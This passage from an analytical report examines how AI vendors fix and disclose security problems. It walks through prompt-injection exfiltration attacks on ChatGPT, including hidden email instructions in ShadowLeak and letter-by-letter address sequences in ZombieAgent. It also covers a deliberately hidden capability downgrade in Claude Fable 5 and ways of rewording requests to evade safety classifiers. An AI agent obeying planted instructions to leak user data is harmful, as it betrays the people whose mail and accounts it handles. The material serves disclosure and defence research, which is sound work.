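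The same rule also flags harmless addresses. If a colleague puts up a page this morning and emails a link to it, the crawler may not have found it by lunchtime, in which case the user will see a warning. OpenAI has therefore reduced false alarms but not eliminated them. How often users see unnecessary warnings depends on how much of the web the crawler covers and how quickly it finds new pages.

OpenAI limits its claim to leaks through the address itself. It does not promise that a page ChatGPT opens will be truthful, free of malicious instructions, or free of attempts to manipulate the user. A prompt injection can still do harm by another route. OpenAI presents the check as one layer among several, alongside training the model to resist prompt injection, building controls into the product, monitoring, and having its own testers attack the system.

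The paper acknowledges a further gap that OpenAI left out of the shorter post. Embrace The Red explains that ChatGPT can still leak information through its choice of addresses. If an attacker has a public page for each letter and digit, and the crawler has recorded them all, the sequence of pages that ChatGPT opens can spell out a word. Each address passes the check because none of them contains private data.

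This kind of leak is slow. At one character per page, a six-digit login code would take six requests and a 1,000-word email would take several thousand, so the remaining risk is greatest for short secrets. Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session, or keep a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit never reaches the attacker's server, though he expects some data could still leak.

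OpenAI's published rule is still harder to check than Microsoft's policy because outsiders cannot read the index, but they can test a prediction based on the rule. Ines could put two harmless pages on her website, link to one publicly for several months and never link to the other. Under the rule, ChatGPT should not automatically open the second page when it finds the address in an email. If it did, she would have found an exception or a fault. Before January 2026 she would not have known which result to expect.

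Rehberger notes that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the safeguard and may build a feature without it. The company's phone and Mac apps lacked the 2023 check for a time. A public paper should help a little, because those developers can read it too.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025, Radware, a security company, found two leaks in ChatGPT that together show what can happen when a vendor blocks one route at a time. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that vendors' own safeguards are inadequate, but it gives a detailed account of what it reported and when.

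The first leak was in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for a report and can read a user's Gmail with permission. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how one email with hidden instructions made the agent find an employee's name and address in another message and send them to Radware's server. The user only had to ask for research on their mailbox. The final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests.

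The 2023 check did not help because it covered images that the user's browser loaded, whereas in ShadowLeak the agent opened the address itself, from OpenAI's servers. Radware saw no comparable limit on which addresses the agent could open. The agent treated the request as suspicious and blocked several early attempts, but inconsistently. Radware learned about the agent's defences by observing the refusals, asking the agent what tools it had and reading the parts of its reasoning that it displayed.

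Radware reported the leak on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne, and dates OpenAI's fix to early August. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as they appeared, even when it was explicitly told to add something to them. This blocked the original attack, in which the agent had to attach the stolen data to the address.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got around the new rule. It gave ChatGPT a complete address for each character, and ChatGPT leaked data by opening the addresses in a particular order. ChatGPT never altered an address, so it never broke the rule. Radware reported the workaround on 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, and dates the next fix to 16 December.

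Rehberger had publicly demonstrated essentially the same weakness with his 36 addresses in December 2023, and suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images in a response. His version used images in the browser, while Radware's used the agent's own browsing, but in both cases the model sends information by choosing among addresses, which OpenAI's ban on altering addresses could not stop. Anyone at OpenAI who reread the 2023 post while designing the ban could have predicted Radware's second attack.

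The ban still has some value. ShadowLeak could send a full name and address in one request, while ZombieAgent needed a request for every character. A company with an urgent leak may reasonably block the fastest route first and work on a broader fix afterwards, but it risks marking the problem as resolved before that fix is ready.

The table shows what each successive limit blocked and what it still allowed. Connectors link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, and Memory stores facts about the user between chats.

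| Limit | What it was meant to stop | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023: a check on image links in the web app | Images that send private data to an attacker's server | Other apps, and later the agent's own browsing |
| After ShadowLeak: ChatGPT opens addresses only as given | Adding private data to an address | Choosing among complete addresses |
| By late 2025: no Memory in a chat after ChatGPT has used Connectors | A malicious email that changes what ChatGPT remembers | Using Memory first and Connectors second |
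| Published January 2026: automatic loading only of addresses in the crawler's index | Any address the crawler has not found | Choosing among addresses it has found |

Radware bypassed the limit on Memory simply by reversing the order of the two features. Its *ZombieAgent* (2026), a separate alert for businesses, argues from such cases that vendors' safeguards are largely rule-based and reactive. The first three rows support this. The fourth fits less well because OpenAI based the rule on a general property, whether an address was already public, and the rule covers attacks that nobody has reported yet.

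The December fix may have been an early version of the rule OpenAI published six weeks later, in January. That rule would have blocked Radware's addresses unless the crawler had already found them. But OpenAI does not mention Radware or the December change in its post, and Radware does not describe the fix.

### Did OpenAI tell Radware its rules?

Radware states as fact that ChatGPT could no longer alter addresses but does not explain how it knew. It probably found out by testing. Its ShadowLeak timeline has the entry "No communication to us" beside the early August fix, and its remark that ChatGPT refused to add anything even when explicitly told to reads like the result of an experiment. Radware had also worked out the agent's earlier defences by experiment.

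OpenAI had a chance to explain the rule to Radware before Radware's second report. In a press release, Radware says that OpenAI acknowledged the issue and notified it of the fix on 3 September, and it praises the company's collaboration. Nothing in Radware's accounts shows that OpenAI described the new limit then, so Radware more likely inferred it from the system's behaviour, though this is unproven.

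The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerability by early August, which seems to conflict with Radware's timeline. Radware was one of the two parties, so its timeline is better evidence of what it heard and when. OpenAI may also have given the August date later. The quoted spokesperson confirmed that the report had come through the bug bounty, welcomed researchers' work and said OpenAI was continually improving its safeguards, but the statement did not describe what the company had changed.

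TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that "Radware said OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16 but did not detail how." Either Radware or OpenAI could be the one that gave no details. The sentence is also about the December fix, so it isn't evidence of how Radware learned the earlier rule.

### Does secrecy keep attackers out?

The most obvious reason for a vendor to stay silent is that an explanation may help attackers. Secrecy did not stop two capable outside teams from independently finding much the same gap in url_safe, whose rule OpenAI had never published. On 10 December 2024, Tenable sent OpenAI a way around the check, and only afterwards learned that Rehberger had found a similar one and presented it at Black Hat Europe. Radware also defeated the ban on altering addresses, in less than two months if the ban was part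 of the August fix.

These examples overstate the weakness of secrecy, though. Rehberger, Tenable and Radware are skilled and patient, and an ordinary criminal might have given up. Researchers also publish their successes far more often than their failures, so there may be no article about an unpublished rule that every attacker has failed to bypass.

A readable rule can show an attacker where to look. Willison (2026) described a leak in the AI assistant of Superhuman, an email service. A malicious email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial and medical ones, to an attacker. Superhuman had a browser policy much like Microsoft's, but it allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and Google Forms stores whatever data a request sends to it. An attacker who read the policy would have seen that entry and could have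 thought of Google Forms, but so could anyone checking the policy for Superhuman. The company issued a fix quickly once it knew about the leak.

The danger of publishing a rule depends a good deal on the rule. A list of exempt websites or forbidden phrases gives an attacker specific things to try. The exemptions for bing.com and windows.net in url_safe were of this kind, and publishing them while they still worked would have been risky. OpenAI loses much less by publishing the index rule, because an attacker who knows it still can't get the crawler to record an address containing a secret the attacker hasn't learned yet. Cryptographers have long aimed for this kind of security, in which a system stays safe even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. The attacker does learn from the rule that only pages the crawler has already found will work, but this is a modest advantage,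 and Rehberger had already made the underlying method public.

When a vendor's rules change often, silence does more harm, because researchers cannot tell which of their findings still apply. A vendor might also say that such rules change too often to be worth documenting. Rehberger dates one round of changes to url_safe to around August 2025, Radware reports another fix in December, and the published rule followed in January, so any description from early 2025 would have been out of date within a year. But a vendor can date its description, as OpenAI did, or describe the principle and leave out details that are likely to change.

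The third argument is that explanations take staff time. A research paper certainly does, but Tenable's sentence about the browser header is short and gives a specialist most of what they need. Unexplained fixes also take staff time, because staff must deal with researchers who ask what changed or report a gap the company already knows about. No vendor in these cases has published figures for either, so it is hard to say which takes more. The argument is a better reason to keep explanations short than to omit them.

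### What researchers, customers and other vendors lose

When a vendor doesn't explain a fix, a researcher can confirm that the old attack fails but cannot easily tell which attacks the vendor meant to block. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials of a prompt injection attack, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism responsible. If they had known it, they could have looked for cases it did not cover.

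A vendor can get much of this benefit without publishing anything. In August 2025, OpenAI could have told Radware that ChatGPT would no longer alter addresses and asked whether that was enough. Radware might well have pointed out the remaining gap before OpenAI marked the report as resolved. Radware's timeline for ShadowLeak shows no such request. It would have been like the retest Postbird asked of Ines, except that the tester would know the rule. Attackers would have learned nothing as long as Radware kept the information private, as it had done with the vulnerability itself since June. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a poor reason to withhold the details of a fix from the person who reported the problem.

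Customers have less information than researchers. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's network had no record of it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) concludes that an affected organisation would have no clear traces to monitor and no forensic evidence. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit the vulnerability, but this is limited reassurance because Radware could not see OpenAI's logs either.

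A business that connected its Gmail accounts to Deep Research in the spring of 2025 would want to know which features were vulnerable, between which dates, and whether OpenAI had searched its logs for signs of an attack. A description of the new rule would not include this information, so vendors would have to provide it separately. The description would still help the business decide whether to keep the connection now, for instance by showing that short secrets remain at more risk than long documents.

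Documentation also helps customers decide whether to use a restriction. In 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits the network requests ChatGPT can make, so that a prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. The help page, quoted in Willison (2026), describes this purpose. A law firm can read the page and decide whether the protection is worth losing some features. It could not make that choice about url_safe in 2023, when OpenAI had neither published the rule nor offered a setting.

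The loss to other vendors is harder to measure. Rehberger has counted dozens of leaks of this type across the AI industry since 2023, so many companies evidently failed to learn from one another. Yet they could have copied some of the fixes. Anyone could read Microsoft's policy from the day it took effect, and Superhuman still allowed a risky domain in a similar policy more than two years later. Another company could copy Microsoft's rule without understanding why its list of allowed domains had to be so short.

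The reasons behind a rule may therefore be more useful to other vendors than the rule itself. OpenAI's post explains why a trusted website can still pass data to an attacker. Its example is a link that redirects the visitor, but the same reasoning applies to Superhuman's problem, which was a form that stored data. OpenAI published the post about two weeks after Willison wrote about Superhuman, too late to help in that case.

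Publishing the reasoning did not end similar leaks either. In July 2026, Willison described one in Claude that exposed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed it by preventing Claude's web-fetching tool from following links in the pages it fetched. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, so a lack of information from other vendors was probably not the main reason the leak had not yet been fixed.

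## What happens when a vendor hides a restriction on purpose?

OpenAI did not explain url_safe, but users could at least see that an image had failed to load. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a restriction designed to give no sign when it was active. The company described the design in its own documentation, then stopped hiding the restriction about a day later after an angry reaction.

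### What the system card said

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is for the public and has extra classifiers, separate systems that check requests for dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

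The original card treated "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, differently from the other subjects. It said that Anthropic would limit Fable 5's help with such work, for example building the systems for a model's first, largest stage of training, spreading that training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which said that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

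The card listed three ways to do this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the company adds to the model's internal calculations to shift its answers. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which a company can apply to some requests without changing the main model. Anthropic did not say which method it would use for which request, or how much worse the answers would be.

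The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also expected little effect on the model's behaviour apart from the intended one, according to a sentence quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service also prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would apply even to customers who ignored the terms. Neither reason explains why the limit had to be invisible, which Anthropic addressed only when it apologised.

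The restriction was therefore undocumented in only some of the senses described earlier. Anthropic had published the restriction's existence, purpose and general methods, but not the rule for flagging a request, and users could not tell when the restriction applied to them.

### How the restriction became known

Readers found the restriction in the system card. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quoted the passage within an hour of the document's posting. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert discussed it the same day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Willison, whose feed dates his own post to 00:37 UTC on 10 June, credited the blogger Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

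Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports instead that researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly sending some requests to a lesser model, and that Anthropic's documentation did not disclose this. Both points conflict with the quoted card, which disclosed the restriction and said Fable 5 would not switch to another model. The early accounts by Willison and Lambert also contain no example of a weakened answer. Engadget may have confused the hidden limit with the visible switch to Opus 4.8, which users were encountering at the same time.

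The LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch post did not mention the restriction. The post listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised to inform users whenever the model switched, so a customer who read only the post could reasonably have concluded that every restriction was visible. Anthropic described the exception in a 319-page document that few customers would read.

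### Objections and defences

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, others to its secrecy, and many to both. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, objected mainly to the restriction. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports Neyshabur's complaint that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Neyshabur also thought that concentrating such capabilities in a few companies would slow science.

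Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said that Anthropic had kept its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's. In the thread Willison quoted, he argued that a company that wants AI development to slow down should bar its own staff from using its best model for that work. Otherwise the leading company keeps extending its lead. This is a strong objection to Anthropic's first reason. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', but its rivals would presumably say the same about theirs.

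Lambert objected to both aspects. He said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work of building models, and he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it had for biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told his followers that the policy strengthened the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

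The LessWrong essay focuses on the practical effects of secrecy. Anthropic's earlier safeguards had often blocked harmless requests, but users could see the block and complain, and the company used their complaints to improve. When the restriction is hidden, users can't report false alarms because they don't see them. Anthropic could also widen the restriction over time, and users would notice at most that the model seemed worse. According to the essay, researchers working on AI safety could not tell whether their projects counted as frontier development, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

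Unlike a refusal, a deliberately weak answer can also mislead the user into wasting work. After a refusal, an engineer can try another model or do the work by hand. If Fable 5 gives her a poorer design for a training system and she believes it is the model's best attempt, she may spend a week building it, and she has paid for the answer. This seems to be the most serious ethical problem with hiding the restriction, and it would remain even if Anthropic were entitled to refuse the request.

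Mowshowitz offered the fullest defence of the policy, though he also called it a serious mistake. He considers it legitimate for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competitors. His explanation for the secrecy is that a visible downgrade shows evaders exactly which requests the classifier catches. They can reword a request until the notice disappears, so the company has to use a broader classifier that catches more innocent people, whereas a hidden restriction can be narrower. The LessWrong essay makes a similar point about automated jailbreaks, some of which repeatedly refine a prompt based on whether a classifier flagged the last attempt.

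The essay then asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful evasion could do more immediate damage. The answer may be that robust visible safeguards take time to build, as Anthropic's later statement suggests, and that the company had them ready for those subjects but not for model development. If so, secrecy was partly a way to meet a release date.

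Mowshowitz also observed that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users cannot see, because training makes models avoid certain subjects or handle them badly. This is true, and it makes a general ban on invisible restrictions hard to define. But a trained inhibition usually affects everyone who asks a given question, and the company may not fully understand it. Anthropic, by contrast, designed its restriction to detect people doing a particular kind of work and give them weaker help without telling them.

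His main argument against the policy is that it could damage trust. A restriction that affects 0.03% of requests may make people suspicious of 3% of them, or of every odd answer about machine learning. He would have preferred a visible downgrade to Opus 4.8, even if it affected ten times as many requests, because users would know what had happened and still get an answer.

### The reversal and what changed

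Anthropic announced the change on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement from the company's developer account. In it, Anthropic explained, much as Mowshowitz does, that a visible safeguard has to be robust because outsiders can probe it, whereas the company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic also accepted that users should be able to see what safeguards are in place, and why.

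The restriction on model development remained, but it now worked like the others:

| | Original design | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Opus 4.8 answers |
| What the app user sees | Nothing | A notice naming the model |
| Flagged request through the API | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Anthropic blocks it and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen a fallback model |
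| Expected false positives | Very few | More, at least at first |

Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June. A changelog at the front records that an earlier version described different safeguards. A later section on the model's welfare still says that the first version of the safeguards modified Claude's capabilities while it was running, and that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. But the changelog only summarises the old passage, so a reader who wants the exact wording of Anthropic's promise of invisibility needs a copy of the earlier version or someone else's quotation. Keeping the old text in an appendix would have been better.

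Critics who disliked the secrecy got most of what they wanted. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, and Neyshabur's and Howard's objections apply equally to the visible and hidden versions. According to a spokesperson quoted in it-daily's *Anthropic Reveals Hidden AI Limits After Developer Outcry*, Anthropic also kept the restriction because it wanted to prevent adversaries of the United States from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

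It is less clear whether the limit on model development continued in the successor model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, mentions biology and cybersecurity in its summary as examples of restricted subjects. These examples neither confirm nor rule out a continuing limit.

Users started to find false positives once the switch was visible. One commenter on the LessWrong essay was downgraded while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said he would not have known without the notice, because the quality of the work was high.

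### Could outsiders have detected it?

His remark suggests how hard the original restriction would have been to find by testing. Suppose an auditor could draw requests at random from all of Fable 5's traffic, and the restriction affected 0.03% of them. The chance that n requests include no affected one is 0.9997 to the power of n. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs:

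n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

That is about 10,000 requests. With 1,000, the chance would be about 26%.

Only Anthropic could draw such a sample, though. An outside company can sample only its own requests, and the affected traffic was supposed to be concentrated in fewer than one organisation in a thousand. Most customers could therefore send a million requests without triggering the restriction, while a few would trigger it often. If those few each sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect roughly 30% of their requests (0.03% divided by 0.1%). They are probably heavy users, so the real share would be lower.

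The auditor must also recognise an affected answer. If Fable 5 ordinarily gives a poor answer 5% of the time, the auditor would expect about 500 ordinary poor answers and three weakened ones in 10,000 requests. The number of ordinary poor answers has a standard deviation of about 22, so the extra three would be indistinguishable from random variation. By the formula used earlier for Postbird's invoice filter, the auditor would need about nine million requests with the restriction and nine million without it to have an 80% chance of noticing the higher failure rate.

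On the same numbers, a single bad answer is weak evidence of a restriction. Even if all three affected answers were bad, they would make up only 3 of 503 bad answers, or 0.6%, so an ordinary customer who blamed the restriction for a bad answer would almost always be wrong. Someone designing a training system for a language model would have much better grounds for suspicion.

Anthropic's test results for a visible safeguard illustrate how an auditor who saw only the scores could easily miss frequent interventions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although safety classifiers had moved Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. The drop was small because Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself. If Anthropic ran 445 independent trials of each model, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

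A targeted test needs far fewer requests because the auditor can send requests about the kinds of work listed in the card as limited. If the classifier catches 80% of requests about distributed training, two such requests give a 96% chance that at least one is affected.

An auditor would need more tasks to tell whether the answers are worse, but the number is still feasible. Suppose the unrestricted model completes 80% of difficult training tasks and the restricted one completes 50%. If the classifier still misses a fifth of the requests, the overall success rate falls to 56%. To detect that drop, the auditor would need about 59 restricted tasks and 59 comparable unrestricted ones.

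Finding a fair comparison is the difficult part. Mythos 5 would be ideal, but most researchers had no access to it. Rank-based statistical audits need a copy of the model, which Anthropic does not release. An auditor could instead give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 tasks on language-model training and equally hard tasks on other software, such as weather forecasting. If Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on the weather software but worse on language-model training, a hidden restriction would be a plausible explanation. Fable 5 might also be weaker at that kind of work, so the auditor would want to repeat the comparison with several subjects just inside and outside Anthropic's description.

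These numbers also bear on the argument that secrecy stops evasion. One commenter on LessWrong argued that a Chinese laboratory would spend a few hours studying the pattern and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal, while ordinary users lacked the resources to notice. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen the unrestricted model's research might find this hard. Both have a point. With a visible notice, an evader can tell after one request whether a disguise has worked, but without one they would need dozens of requests under the assumptions above. Secrecy would therefore slow an automated search considerably, but it would not stop a well-funded competitor, the kind of customer Anthropic was most concerned about.

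### The complaints of April 2026

Two months before Fable 5, many users were convinced that Anthropic had quietly weakened Claude, and they had a lot of evidence that something was wrong. Most of them used Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads, writes and runs programs. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes.

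The most detailed evidence came from an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ (2026), she examined 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of Claude's displayed reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude opens a file or runs a command. She found that Claude used to read several files before making a change but had begun editing much sooner. She also found less reasoning, which she linked to the poorer work.

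Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading part of the data. Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning, so shorter visible reasoning did not show that Claude was thinking less. This was a fair objection to one of her measures, but it does not explain why the tool calls showed Claude opening fewer files before editing.

Demand for Claude had grown quickly, the service had suffered outages, and Anthropic had tightened limits at busy times, so many users suspected that the company was making Claude work less to save computing power. Cherny confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting to medium in early March, but said it did so because users had complained that Claude used too many tokens. He said a pop-up had announced the change. A spokesperson denied that the company degraded its models to cope with demand.

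On 23 April the company published its explanation in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). It traced the complaints to three changes, whose dates gu-log (2026) also quotes:

| Change | In effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning unless the user changed the setting |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
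| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code in combination with other instructions |

Anthropic said the API had not been affected. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not the cause. InfoQ found that the symptoms Laurenzo described broadly matched Anthropic's account, though it did not confirm all her claims.

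The users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but their claim about motive remains unproven. The bug in the second row looks like an accident, since nobody benefits when Claude Code forgets its earlier reasoning at every turn. The change in the first row is harder to judge because Anthropic chose to reduce the default effort, which would save users tokens and the company computing power. Either motive could have led to the same drop in reasoning, so even a perfect analysis of session files could not show which one was behind it. Internal messages or planning documents might, but Anthropic has published only its own conclusions.

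Some complaints may also have been unrelated to the changes. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) suggests that as people get used to a model, their expectations rise and they notice its flaws more. Laurenzo's records are therefore better evidence than anyone's impressions, though they come from one group of users, whose tasks may have changed over the period.

Even Anthropic, which began investigating in early March, could not at first reproduce the problems or easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation. InfoQ reports that employees had been using different builds of the product, that the bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a change in instructions. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. If the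 company's engineers could not recognise changes they had made themselves, outsiders had little chance of inferring the reasons for them.

In April, users saw poor output and inferred a deliberate policy, which Anthropic denied. In June, Anthropic stated a deliberate policy that apparently nobody had noticed in the output. Poor answers are therefore weak evidence of a deliberate policy, and one may exist even when answers seem normal. In both cases, the best evidence of what Anthropic had done came from the company's own documents.

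This makes the accuracy of those documents important. In its April explanation, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5, whose performance it intentionally degraded for certain requests. The April statement made no exception for narrow safeguards disclosed in a system card. Anthropic might reasonably distinguish such safeguards from secretly weakening a product to save money, but a customer who had relied on the statement would have had no reason to search the Fable 5 card for an exception.

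## Which reports do vendors accept, and what happens to the rest?

Before a vendor fixes or explains anything, its staff must agree that the report describes a vulnerability. Postbird accepted Ines's report because it showed private data reaching a stranger. If she had instead reported that she could make the assistant write an insulting poem, many vendors would have rejected the report or told her to send it elsewhere.

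The most systematic evidence about these rules comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies.

### How the Edinburgh team studied the policies

The team drew its vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm that companies consult when buying software. The team used nine of Gartner's categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted each company once. It included only companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, which excluded those that merely put a chatbot on their website.

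For each vendor, the researchers looked for a reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, through search engines, on the company's website and in security.txt files, a standard place for website owners to list a security contact. They found 168 documents, some of which were little more than an email address. They sorted the text under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and response times. Most of the headings came from earlier research on ordinary software.

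They identified 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities and divided the relevant passages into 422 short units, which they labelled by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then labelled the rest. The team also compared old and new versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

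To see whether vendors' rules matched real problems, the researchers used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures that journalists, users and researchers submit. Of its 1,130 entries up to December 2024, 320 involved vendors whose policies mentioned AI. The researchers also classified 260 papers on AI attacks from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

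This method works well for finding out what vendors promise, but it can't show how many reports they accept, because the researchers didn't submit any reports or see the vendors' records.

### What the policies cover

The team found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%), though about a quarter of those published some general information about their security. Of all the vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Model providers did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, while 68% of data science platforms had none. Piao and colleagues suggest that those platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

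Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table gives the team's counts for some of the types of report the vendors mentioned. Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its private details, by sending it queries. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer.

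| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
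| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is the share of policy mentions that put it in scope (10 of 14), not the share of AI vendors that accept such reports. Ten vendors would be about 4% of the 264. Most of the others have no policy or don't mention prompt injection, and some of them may accept reports of it under their general rules.

The numbers are also so small that if one vendor changed its mind, the figure for adversarial examples would fall from 80% to 60%, so the order of the middle rows means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more informative. Vendors readily accept a report that someone can read another customer's data, and they mostly reject a report that a model said something false or forbidden.

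Piao and colleagues found that vendors were most likely to accept AI vulnerabilities defined by the security violation, such as unauthorised access to data, and less likely to accept those defined by the name of an attack, such as "jailbreak". This suggests that Ines should title her report "Email assistant sends private subject lines to strangers" and mention prompt injection further down. The study did not test whether changing only a report's title makes vendors more likely to accept it, but she loses nothing by following the advice.

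Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrated impact as a reason for exclusion, and seven said the supposed attack was only the model's expected behaviour. Five excluded problems that a tester cannot reproduce consistently, which is a difficult rule for systems whose answers vary from run to run. Four accepted the risk because they considered it low, and two said they had no way to patch the problem.

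When vendors accepted AI reports, they usually paid the same rates as for other reports. The team found 33 bug bounties with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same prices for all vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI reports than for most comparable ones, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than its top reward for an ordinary one.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

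The study divides the vendors into three groups, and Piao and colleagues give their sizes in the conference abstract as 46, 115 and 103.

| Group | Vendors | What a researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Nine vendors encourage AI reports and explain their rules, 29 list AI products or attacks in a general policy, and eight send AI reports to a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | A policy or contact address, but nothing about AI |
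| Restrictive | 103 | No channel at all at 96 vendors, and an explicit refusal of AI reports at seven |

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because 96 of its members have no published way to receive any report. Some may not have set up a security process yet. Only seven had considered AI reports and refused them, and at least one, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. The totals also don't quite match, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53, but the study elsewhere counts 48 vendors that mention AI.

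When a vendor's policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, a researcher can infer little from it about how the vendor will respond to a report. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, didn't mention them in its policy, yet it had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs through its agent and published an advisory about it. Another 49 vendors whose policies didn't mention AI vulnerabilities used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI categories to their reporting forms. A researcher can select "prompt injection" on one of these forms without knowing whether the vendor considers it in scope.

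The eight vendors with a separate channel include OpenAI, GitHub and Brave. Reporters may be sent to an online form, a button in the app or an address for the team that develops the model. Brave did not accept "AI misuse" or "issues with models" as vulnerabilities in its own products, though an attack that leaks a user's data may not fit either description. Piao and colleagues do not know which department reads the reports sent through these channels and recommend further research. A data scientist who can retrain the model may be the right person to receive a report about harmful output, but may have no procedure for acknowledging it or telling the reporter what happened.

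### What four large vendors accepted in 2025

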